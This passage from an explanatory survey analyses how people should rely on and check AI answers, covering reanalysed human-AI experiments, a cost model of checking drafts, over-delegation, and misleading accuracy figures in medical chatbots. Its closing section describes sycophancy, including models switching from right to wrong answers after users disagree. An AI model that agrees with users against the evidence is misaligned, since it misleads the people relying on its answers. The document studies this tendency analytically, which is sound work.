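| Follows at random, at the right rate | 84% | 86.7 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Follows at random, too rarely | 75% | 85.0 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Never follows | 0% | 70.0 | 22.0 | 0 |

The user who follows the model at the right rate, but at random, scores lower than the one who always follows it. Moving someone to an "appropriate" level of reliance can therefore lower her score if she doesn't also know when to follow the model.

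Whether always following the model counts as over-reliance now depends on what the user knows. This woman loses 2 points by always following it, because she ignores her own well-founded confidence. If she had no idea which questions she knew well, the benchmark would be 90, and always following the model would be the best she could do.

Someone who always follows the model can't choose the wrong questions to follow it on, so the split counts all of her loss as reliance loss, even if the real problem is that she can't tell good answers from bad. Dividing by the value of combining makes losses look very large when that value is small, and the result is undefined when it is zero. The framework covers only choices between two existing answers, so it doesn't apply directly to someone who moves her estimate partway towards the model's.

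### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments with older AI systems.

Lai and Tan asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with varying amounts of help from an AI. People did better with more help, but whenever the AI gave a recommendation, they scored below the rational baseline, so they would have done better by always following it. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from considering people's judgments alongside the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was badly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. Telling people the AI's accuracy helped more than highlighting words in the review, mainly because it reduced discrimination loss.

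Bansal and colleagues had used an AI about as accurate as their participants and gave them questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations of its answers didn't help further. They suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance very little. People had gained only a small part of the possible improvement, mostly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions, so lowering their general trust in it would not have helped much.

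In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in performance. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Answering first may help people follow an AI about as often as they should without helping them spot its errors.

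Estimates of the discrimination losses depend on how the benchmark is calculated. Almost every hotel review or defendant is unique, so researchers can't measure how often the AI is right in exactly that kind of case. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal decision-maker knew how each observed case would turn out. This overstates what anyone could have achieved, so it makes people look worse at discrimination than they are. The researchers repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives a more cautious estimate, and report that their conclusions held.

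### What good discrimination is worth

People should still learn to spot wrong answers, because a user who always follows a model can never do better than it does. A user who is good at telling right answers from wrong ones can, and the value of combining is the size of that gain. In the example, the woman gains nothing if she has no useful signs to go on, 2 points if she knows when she is sure, and 7 points if she can always tell who is right. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) develops this into a measure of how much a person's judgments could add to an AI's decisions, or the other way round.

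However, people who sometimes misjudge when to overrule the AI can do worse than if they always followed it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person changes their answer only when the AI disagrees, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it.

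With two options, this gives a simple test. A user gains by sometimes rejecting the model's answers only if

(share of wrong answers she rejects) / (share of right answers she rejects) > *p*/(1 − *p*)

To improve on the accuracy of a model that is right 75 percent of the time, a user who sometimes overrules it must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 90 percent, the ratio must be above nine, and at 99 percent, above 99. As models improve, even users who remain just as good at spotting errors will find it harder to add anything by overruling them.

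In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right 75 percent of the time, people's ratio was only about 1.4, less than half of what they needed, so they did worse than the AI. Shaw and Nave's participants did much better when given a bonus and feedback, reaching a ratio of 5.4. If everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one, that ratio would be high enough to improve on a model that is right up to about 84 percent of the time.

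An AI's stated confidence can also help people decide when to follow it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AIs that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When it separated them better, participants working with the AI gained more over whichever did better alone, the participant or the AI. The gain rose by about 2 points for a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance that an AI was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one.

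### Do people and AI do better together?

A person and an AI show complementarity, or synergy, when they do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was until recently the main summary of the evidence. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

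The average combines opposite results. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. In one study that used the same design for several tasks, people classified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

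Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Another explanation is that people tend to start from their own answer and change it only when they have doubts. That works well if they are usually right, but if the AI is more accurate, they would do better to start from its answer.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second comparison used only 171 results, from 54 experiments, because most researchers hadn't tested the AI by itself. Leaving out unusual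 experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That comparison is exploratory, but the result makes sense because dividing the work means people don't have to choose between two complete answers.

"The better of the two" is a demanding comparison because researchers pick the winner after seeing the scores, while a user has to guess beforehand. The studies also measured many things besides accuracy, including speed and creativity. Still, the results suggest that when the AI is better at answering questions, people who consult it often lose some of its advantage by overruling it.

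Campagner and colleagues provide detailed counts that show this happening. The counts come from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made their final decision. The last two columns cover only the cases in which either the clinician or the AI, but not both, was right at first.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Clinicians stuck to their view | AI wrong when they did |
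|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |

Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in the last three studies, where clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, always following the AI would have been better, by half a point to nearly six points. Campagner and colleagues describe these as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in those four studies, when only the clinician or only the AI was right, clinicians kept their own view in 68 to 87 percent of cases, and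 were usually wrong to. This suggests that the problem was instead under-reliance, by the decision-based definition, unless the clinicians had reasons the data don't show.

People may still know things that current models don't. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, with the majority answers of groups of three people on 3,957 questions. The questions involved judging facts, reasoning and AI behaviour, and the researchers chose them to be hard for both. The people were right 62.5 percent of the time and the model 65.3 percent. Only the people were right on 12.7 percent of questions and only the model on 15.5 percent, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 percent. If the people's errors had been independent of the model's, that score would have been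 about 87 percent.

Nobody has found a reliable way to make that choice. Shi and colleagues tested automatic rules for choosing between the two answers, using 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and other settings. Even the best rule for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with GPT-5-mini, which was far more accurate than the people recruited for the study. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. The best rule scored 69.3 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for the model alone, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), averaging the best human forecaster's predictions about new businesses with the best model's also did not improve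 on the model alone.

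## How much checking is worth its cost?

A user can often check the model's answer before following or rejecting it. Checking takes time, so it is worth doing only if it prevents enough harm. A rational user will therefore leave some answers unchecked even though she knows they may be wrong.

Suppose the woman's chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, and she could settle the question in two minutes by fetching an atlas. If a wrong answer would cause her ten minutes of trouble, she would lose one minute on average by not checking, which is less than the two minutes checking takes. She should write "Germany" and accept a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If a wrong answer would cause her an hour of trouble, she would lose six minutes on average by not checking, so she should get the atlas.

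A reader can settle a simple question of geography immediately by looking in an atlas. Someone checking a long AI-written report doesn't know whether it contains an error, so she also has to decide when to stop looking.

### A model of checking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend checking an AI's draft. The model has four quantities, with all costs in minutes:

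- *q* is the probability that the draft contains an error.
- *κ* (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error she finds.
- *c* is the cost of an error that slips through, whoever ends up paying it.

The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), a formula Lijo takes from the mathematics of searching for hidden objects. If *κ* is five minutes, a user finds 63 percent of errors within five minutes and 86 percent within ten. With each further minute of checking, the user finds fewer errors than in the minute before.

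Finding an error saves her *c* − *R* minutes. At the start, a minute of checking therefore saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ* minutes, which is more than the minute it costs only if *q* is above

*q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

Above that threshold, she should continue until another minute no longer pays for itself, which happens after

*V* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†)

In Lijo's example, errors take five minutes to find on average (*κ* = 5) and ten to repair (*R* = 10), and one that slips through costs ten hours (*c* = 600). The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. If fewer drafts than that contain errors, she shouldn't check at all. The formulas give these results for different error rates:

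| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Chance of finding an error | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

### Faster but not cleaner

The last column barely changes. As long as checking is worthwhile, about the same share of errors remains in the user's finished work whether the AI is wrong 30 percent of the time or 1 percent. She keeps checking until the chance that she has missed an error falls to 0.85 percent. A better model gets her there sooner, which saves time but doesn't make her work more accurate. Her work contains fewer errors only when the model's error rate drops below the threshold and she stops checking.

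In this example, raising a model's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent saves her 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. Raising it further to 99.9 percent saves less than a minute, but cuts the errors that get through from 0.85 to 0.1 percent.

Making errors easier to find can reduce both the number of errors missed and the time spent checking. If finding an error took 2.5 minutes on average instead of five, the threshold would halve to 0.42 percent, and so would the share of drafts that go out with an error. With an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time, she would also spend 7.9 minutes checking instead of 12.3.

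Checking also limits how much time an AI can save. On the professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts took 404 minutes on average to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. As Lijo points out, someone who reviews everything can therefore finish at most about 3.7 times faster, however good the model is.

### Too much trust and too little

The user has to act on her estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, but she thinks it is wrong 1 percent of the time. She checks for less than a minute instead of 12.3 minutes and feels very productive. But 8.5 percent of her drafts now go out with an error, and after counting the harm from those errors, she loses 33.5 minutes per draft.

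If she makes an equally large mistake in the other direction and believes that every draft contains an error, she checks for 24 minutes. The extra checking takes time but catches more errors, so her net loss is only 7 minutes per draft. Lijo advises anyone who is bound to misjudge a model to trust it too little rather than too much.

The advice to err toward distrust is sound for mediocre models but not for very good ones. If a model is wrong 2 percent of the time, someone who believes its error rate is a tenth of that won't check at all, and loses about 2.5 minutes per draft. Someone who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses 7 minutes. In this example, too much distrust wastes more time than too much trust once the true error rate falls below about 3 percent.

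*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort among many projects. Workers who overrate an AI put too little effort into each project, so over some range a better AI lowers their total output. If they underrate it, a better AI still raises their output, but more slowly.

Nobody can read a model's error rate off its packaging, so a user who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the rate is below her threshold. In Lijo's example, she would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind without finding a single error to be 95 percent confident of that. (The number is roughly three divided by the threshold.)

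A user who only wants the lowest average cost needs less evidence. If she starts out thinking that every error rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, 116 error-free drafts are enough to bring the error rate she expects down to 0.85 percent. Either number is far more drafts than most people will ever check on one kind of task.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that the user wants to minimise her total expected time, including time lost to errors she misses. The exact formulas also depend on the search curve above and on the user checking for a period she set in advance, even if she finds an error sooner.

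If errors get easier or harder to find as the search goes on, the formula for checking time fails, and the share of errors that get through changes with the quality of the model. If the user stops at the first error she finds, slightly more drafts go out with an error when the model is better: 0.84 percent when the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, compared with 0.60 percent when it is wrong 30 percent of the time. The direction of the over-trust result holds for any search curve, so someone who overrates the AI never checks longer than someone who knows its true error rate, and never lets fewer errors through.

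Another assumption of the model is that errors are no harder to find when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. Its participants missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and in one study they missed more than half when only 10 percent of the items were targets. If users also tend to miss rare errors, they could catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors than the formula implies.

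Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, not people. A version of Claude checked short briefs, some with a planted wrong figure, against company filings. Its instructions gave the cost of each lookup and of each missed error. At those costs, a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs had errors. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked everything or nothing in 96 percent of reviews, and it switched from nothing to everything as the error rate rose from 2 to 5 percent. The formula predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate.

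In another test, 30 percent of the briefs had errors, but the instructions to the reviewer, a program, gave the error rate as 3 percent. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model predicts this effect of over-trust, but the test is weak evidence about how people behave because the program was doing the arithmetic in its instructions.

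### When someone else pays for the errors

Lijo's user counts all the harm from a missed error, even if it falls on someone else, but real workers may not. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who weighs her effort against her own stake in the result, which is smaller than her employer's. She can do a task herself, or give it to the AI and either check the result or use it unchecked.

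In one illustrative example, a worker does 75 percent of tasks correctly and the AI 65 percent. A success is worth 14 units more to her than a failure, so using the AI unchecked lowers her expected payoff by 10 percent of 14, or 1.4 units. If doing the task herself takes more than 1.4 units of effort, and she is too bad at finding errors for checking to be worthwhile, she does best to use the less accurate AI without checking it.

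To her employer, however, a success is worth 26 units more than a failure. The employer therefore loses 2.6 units per task and gains at most 1.5 from the effort she saves. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. The worker knows exactly how good the AI is and judges her own interests correctly.

Small differences between workers can lead to large differences in behaviour. For example, two workers are equally poor at finding errors, but one needs 1.39 units of effort to do a task and the other needs 1.41. The first does every task herself and gets 75 percent right, while the second gives every task to the AI and gets 65 percent right. This happens because each delegated task changes the worker's payoff by the same amount, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is best. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as a worker delegates more,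 the switch becomes gradual, but workers still over-delegate.

A better AI can even make some workers' results worse. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65 to 70 percent, poor checkers who need between 0.7 and 1.4 units of effort per task also stop doing the work themselves, and their success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent. Good checkers, by contrast, gain a great deal from AI. A worker who caught all of the original AI's errors and redid those tasks with her usual 75 percent accuracy would get 91 percent right.

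These numbers are only an illustration, and the paper doesn't estimate how common over-delegation is. There is also no conflict when a person asks a chatbot for her own purposes and bears all the consequences of a mistake. If she still checks too little, the cause must be something else, such as trusting the chatbot too much.

An employer could pay workers for accurate results, but this gets more expensive as AI improves. Careful checking changes the result only when the AI has made an error, so if errors become ten times rarer, the bonus for accuracy has to be ten times larger to make the same effort worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that the cost of keeping people checking this way grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes similar work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. The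 problem is serious mainly when rare errors do great harm, because otherwise the employer should also want less checking as errors become rarer.

### Do people weigh costs and stakes?

Experiments on how effort affects checking began before chatbots were common. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that people accept wrong suggestions partly because checking isn't worth the effort. To test this, they had 731 people choose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time, and varied both the effort and the reward.

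People accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI also highlighted its route, which visibly crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Written directions ("left, left, up") took more work to follow and didn't help. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version.

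These results fit a trade-off between effort and accuracy, but people may also have accepted more errors in harder mazes because they tried to check and failed. A test that varied the reward is more convincing. Another 114 people each did equally hard mazes with a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and with a bonus of 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. This agrees with the film experiments, in which people asked for less AI advice when money was at stake.

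Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied checking more directly. They paid people to judge whether statements were true, with a Google search link beside each one. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true and knew that these probabilities were accurate on average. They spent less time on a statement when the probability was near 0 or 100 percent and more when it was near 50 percent, as a sensible checker would. Seeing the probability also reduced the share of statements for which they used an outside source, from 69 to 63 percent.

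People who saw the AI's probability did a lot of checking that wasn't worth the time. In the second stage of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, they spent 45 seconds on each statement and were right 72.3 percent of the time. Always following the AI would have made them right about 73 percent of the time with no checking. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people judged only the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9 percent and the average time fell to 20 seconds per statement. Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's probabilities too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, they estimate that even the best division of work would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

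Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested consultants on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants given the model finished in 30.9 minutes on average and were right 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5 percent for those without it. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worth it only if a wrong answer would take less than about 49 minutes to fix. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have had little reason to care about mistakes in an experiment, and the published data can't show which.

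Outside experiments with explicit rewards, the evidence is mostly self-reported. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9 percent of respondents said high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check AI answers. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) also mentioned the consequences of a mistake, but some said they check only when an answer looks strange, which saves effort but misses plausible errors.

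People's checks can also be less informative than the time they take would suggest. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 87 percent of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but participants tended to stop as soon as one source agreed with the chatbot. Some asked the same chatbot whether its answer was right. Some agreed with the chatbot even when it contradicted other sources, which Yazan and colleagues interpret as choosing to trust it rather than put more effort into checking.

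People respond to effort and rewards roughly as the theory predicts, but they don't check the right amount and don't always choose the right answers to check. No experiment has yet tested Lijo's formulas on people by varying both the AI's error rate and the loss from a mistake.

### A trivial fact and a drug dose

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether Colombia or Germany has more people, only because it came up at dinner. Looking it up would take a minute, and the embarrassment of being wrong would be as bad for her as losing five minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the chatbot is wrong more than 20 percent of the time. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, then over 100 such questions, not checking would save her 100 minutes and leave her with about ten wrong answers, which together would be as bad as losing 50 minutes. An outcome-based measure would count all ten as over-reliance,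 even though she would be right not to check.

Now suppose she asks how much of a medicine to give a small child. The chatbot might be far more reliable on this question and give a dangerous dose only once in 1,000 answers. But if she would give up 1,000 hours to avoid the harm, relying on an unchecked answer is as bad, on average, as losing an hour, and reading the label takes a minute. She should check unless the chatbot gives a dangerous dose less than once in 60,000 answers, and she would need about 180,000 correct answers in a row to be 95 percent confident of that. Her own experience with the chatbot will fall far short of that number, so it can't justify skipping the label. And since the label gives the dose anyway, she would save time by reading it first.

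## When does a good accuracy record mislead?

A model's accuracy record can mislead a user if her question differs from the test questions. Hers may be harder, or of a kind the model handles badly. She may also describe it less completely than the testers did, or reveal which answer she favours. Even a correct published figure can then be the wrong basis for deciding whether to follow the model.

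Suppose a model gets 90 percent of a test right, and questions like hers make up a tenth of the test. The model could be right on all of those or wrong on all of them and still score 90 percent overall. In general, if the model's overall accuracy is *p* and questions like hers make up a share *w* of the test, its accuracy on them could be as low as

1 − (1 − *p*)/*w*

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. With an overall accuracy of 99 percent and a share of one-tenth, the model must be right on at least 90 percent of questions like hers. A very high score therefore offers some protection on common kinds of question, but not on rare ones.

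### The questions that reach a person

An AI can answer the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to people, who then see its answers only on the questions where it is least reliable. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 percent of the main test questions correctly. The researchers then took the questions on which it was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions in the final analysis, GPT-5-mini's own answer was right 46 times, or 37.7 percent. People adopted its suggestion 77.0 percent of the time when it was right and 61.0 percent when it was wrong.

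Someone who knew only the overall figure would have expected the model to be right on these questions almost twice as often as it was. Even so, people who saw the model's suggestions were right 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for people who answered without help. When the model was wrong and people rejected its suggestions, they found the right answer only 28.9 percent of the time. If a mistake would have serious consequences, it would be better to ask someone who knows more than to act on either the model's answer or one's own.

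Handing off the low-confidence questions also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. In three of the datasets, where the task was to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On tasks like these, an AI is no more likely to be right on the questions it keeps than on the ones it hands off.

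Chatbot users also select questions, because they mostly ask about things they don't know. Suppose the woman with the Colombia hunch has 100 geography questions and a chatbot that would get 90 of them right. She is sure of 50 answers and asks only about the other 50. If the chatbot would get 49 right among the questions she is sure of and 41 right among the rest, its accuracy on the questions she asks is 82 percent. Testing it on questions she can answer herself would mislead her even more, because she would conclude that it is right 98 percent of the time. It is hard to measure how large this effect is in everyday use, because chat logs don't include the questions people answered for themselves.

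### Tasks that look alike

A model can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same to the user. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (working paper 2023, journal version March 2026), reports the best-known evidence, an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom had GPT-4. On creative product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work about 40 percent higher in quality, according to a 2026 summary of the paper by Business Data Solutions.

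The other task, mentioned earlier, was a business case that required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with interviews. The two groups with GPT-4, one of which also received advice on writing prompts, were faster but on average about 19 percentage points less likely to be right than consultants without it.

A consultant who had used GPT-4 for product work would have seen it do well, and that record would have misled her about the business case. But the researchers chose a single task for its difficulty, so the experiment can't show how often a good record misleads people in ordinary work.

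Models newer than GPT-4 can do far more, but their abilities are still uneven. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an international safety report's finding that leading systems excel in difficult fields but fail at some counting, spatial reasoning and recovery from errors in long tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that AI is not yet reliable enough in complex real-world tasks. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's accuracy ranged from 98.3 percent on a set of short factual questions to 19.3 percent on very hard academic ones.

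The parts of an answer that a reader can judge may also be better than the parts she can't. A patient can see that an answer is clear and well organised, but usually can't tell whether its reasoning is sound. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), medical experts graded answers from versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on clinical tasks. All three models met all five criteria for style and seven of the eight for following instructions, but only 28 to 42 percent of the 123 criteria for clinical reasoning. With so few style criteria, the perfect scores mean little by themselves.

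A model's ability may be uneven because it has learned some step of a task only partly. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network trained on an artificial task in which the right prediction depends on an intermediate sum. The network learned a version of the sum that worked for some inputs and not others, which explained part of its errors. A user who sees only the final answers cannot tell which inputs it works for.

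### Averages within a single task

Even an accuracy figure for one narrow task can be too broad. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's health chatbot judges the urgency of medical problems. Doctors wrote the cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's sex and race. The table covers the cases with a single correct answer.

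| What the patient should do | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and monitor symptoms | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |
| All cases | 480 | 66.3% |

The overall accuracy of 66 percent describes none of these groups well, and it is most misleading for emergencies, where an error could be fatal. In just over half of its responses to emergencies, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital immediately.

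But the figure for emergencies averages very different cases. It comes from only two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned the same asthma attack. In a separate test on strokes and three other textbook emergencies, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is progressing. To use either figure, a patient would need to know which kind of emergency she had, which is close to what she was asking the chatbot.

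A record may also stop applying when the model changes. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' cancer treatment recommendations with clinical guidelines. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.158 for strict agreement with the guidelines, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.230. The newer version committed to a course of action more readily, often the wrong one. A user who had checked hundreds of the old version's answers would have to start checking again with the new one.

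### The form of the question

Many published accuracy figures come from multiple-choice exams, and changing the form of a question can change a model's score a lot. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 85.29 to 48.53 percent. The model may have been matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning through the questions, but the new version is also harder for anyone, since choosing "none" requires ruling out every other option.

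The form of a test can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency and, according to a reply to their study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), did not let it ask clarifying questions. In the reply's own tests, more natural interaction raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and responses to one of the two emergencies, a dangerous complication of diabetes, were always correct. So a patient who chats freely and describes her symptoms well might get better advice than the original figures imply.

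### What gets lost in conversation

People often don't describe their symptoms well enough. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what care the patient needed and which conditions might be responsible. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all language models from 2024. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

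The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions, but in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations when participants described the problem in their own words. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5 percent of the time. People without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

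The first loss came partly from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of these, the participant added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

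The second loss occurred when people chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0 percent of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Part of this loss reflects their shorter lists, because Bean and colleagues counted a list as correct if any condition on it was relevant.

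The question about what care the patient needed avoids that problem, since everyone chose one of five options. Given the full description, the models chose correctly 56.3 percent of the time on average. Participants who consulted them chose correctly less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as people without a language model. This gap is much smaller than the one for naming conditions, but someone who relied on the models' own scores would still have expected participants to do better than they did.

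Other common tests didn't predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on licensing-exam questions about the relevant illnesses, while fewer than 20 percent of the people who consulted it answered correctly. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios.

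A newer study suggests that a chatbot can recover some of the missing information by asking better questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as most public chatbots do, while the other four asked a series of questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers assessed the lists for 517 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis. The four chatbots that interviewed users were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the one that didn't.

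The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, so poor information from the user doesn't by itself make a human adviser the better choice. But the study relied on participants to report their diagnoses correctly, and it measured only how accurate the lists were, not whether people would pick out the right diagnosis from them. Participants in the British study lost the most accuracy at that step.

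### When the model agrees with the user

Users often tell a model what they think before it answers. Suppose the woman asks, "It's Colombia, isn't it?" If the model tends to agree with users, she might get a yes even if Colombia is wrong, so the yes is weak evidence that Colombia is right. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

In the earlier example, she is right 70 percent of the time, the model is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Now suppose that the model repeats her answer on some randomly chosen questions.

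| How often the model repeats her answer | Chance it is right when it agrees with her | Chance it is right when it disagrees | Its accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 79% | 90% |
| Half the time | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| Always | 70% | – | 70% |

This model would score 90 percent in every row on a test in which nobody gives an opinion. The more often it repeats her answer, the less she learns from its agreement, and in the last row she learns nothing from it. Its disagreement remains just as informative, because it disagrees only when it has worked out its own answer. This no longer holds if she argues and the model switches to her answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research by Fanous and colleagues in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 percent of cases after a user disagreed.

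A model can have good reason to take a user's opinion into account, since users are sometimes right. *BASIL* (2025) therefore measures sycophancy against Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. But even if the model gives the user's opinion the right weight, its answer is no longer independent of that opinion, so a user who treats the answer as a second opinion counts her own twice.

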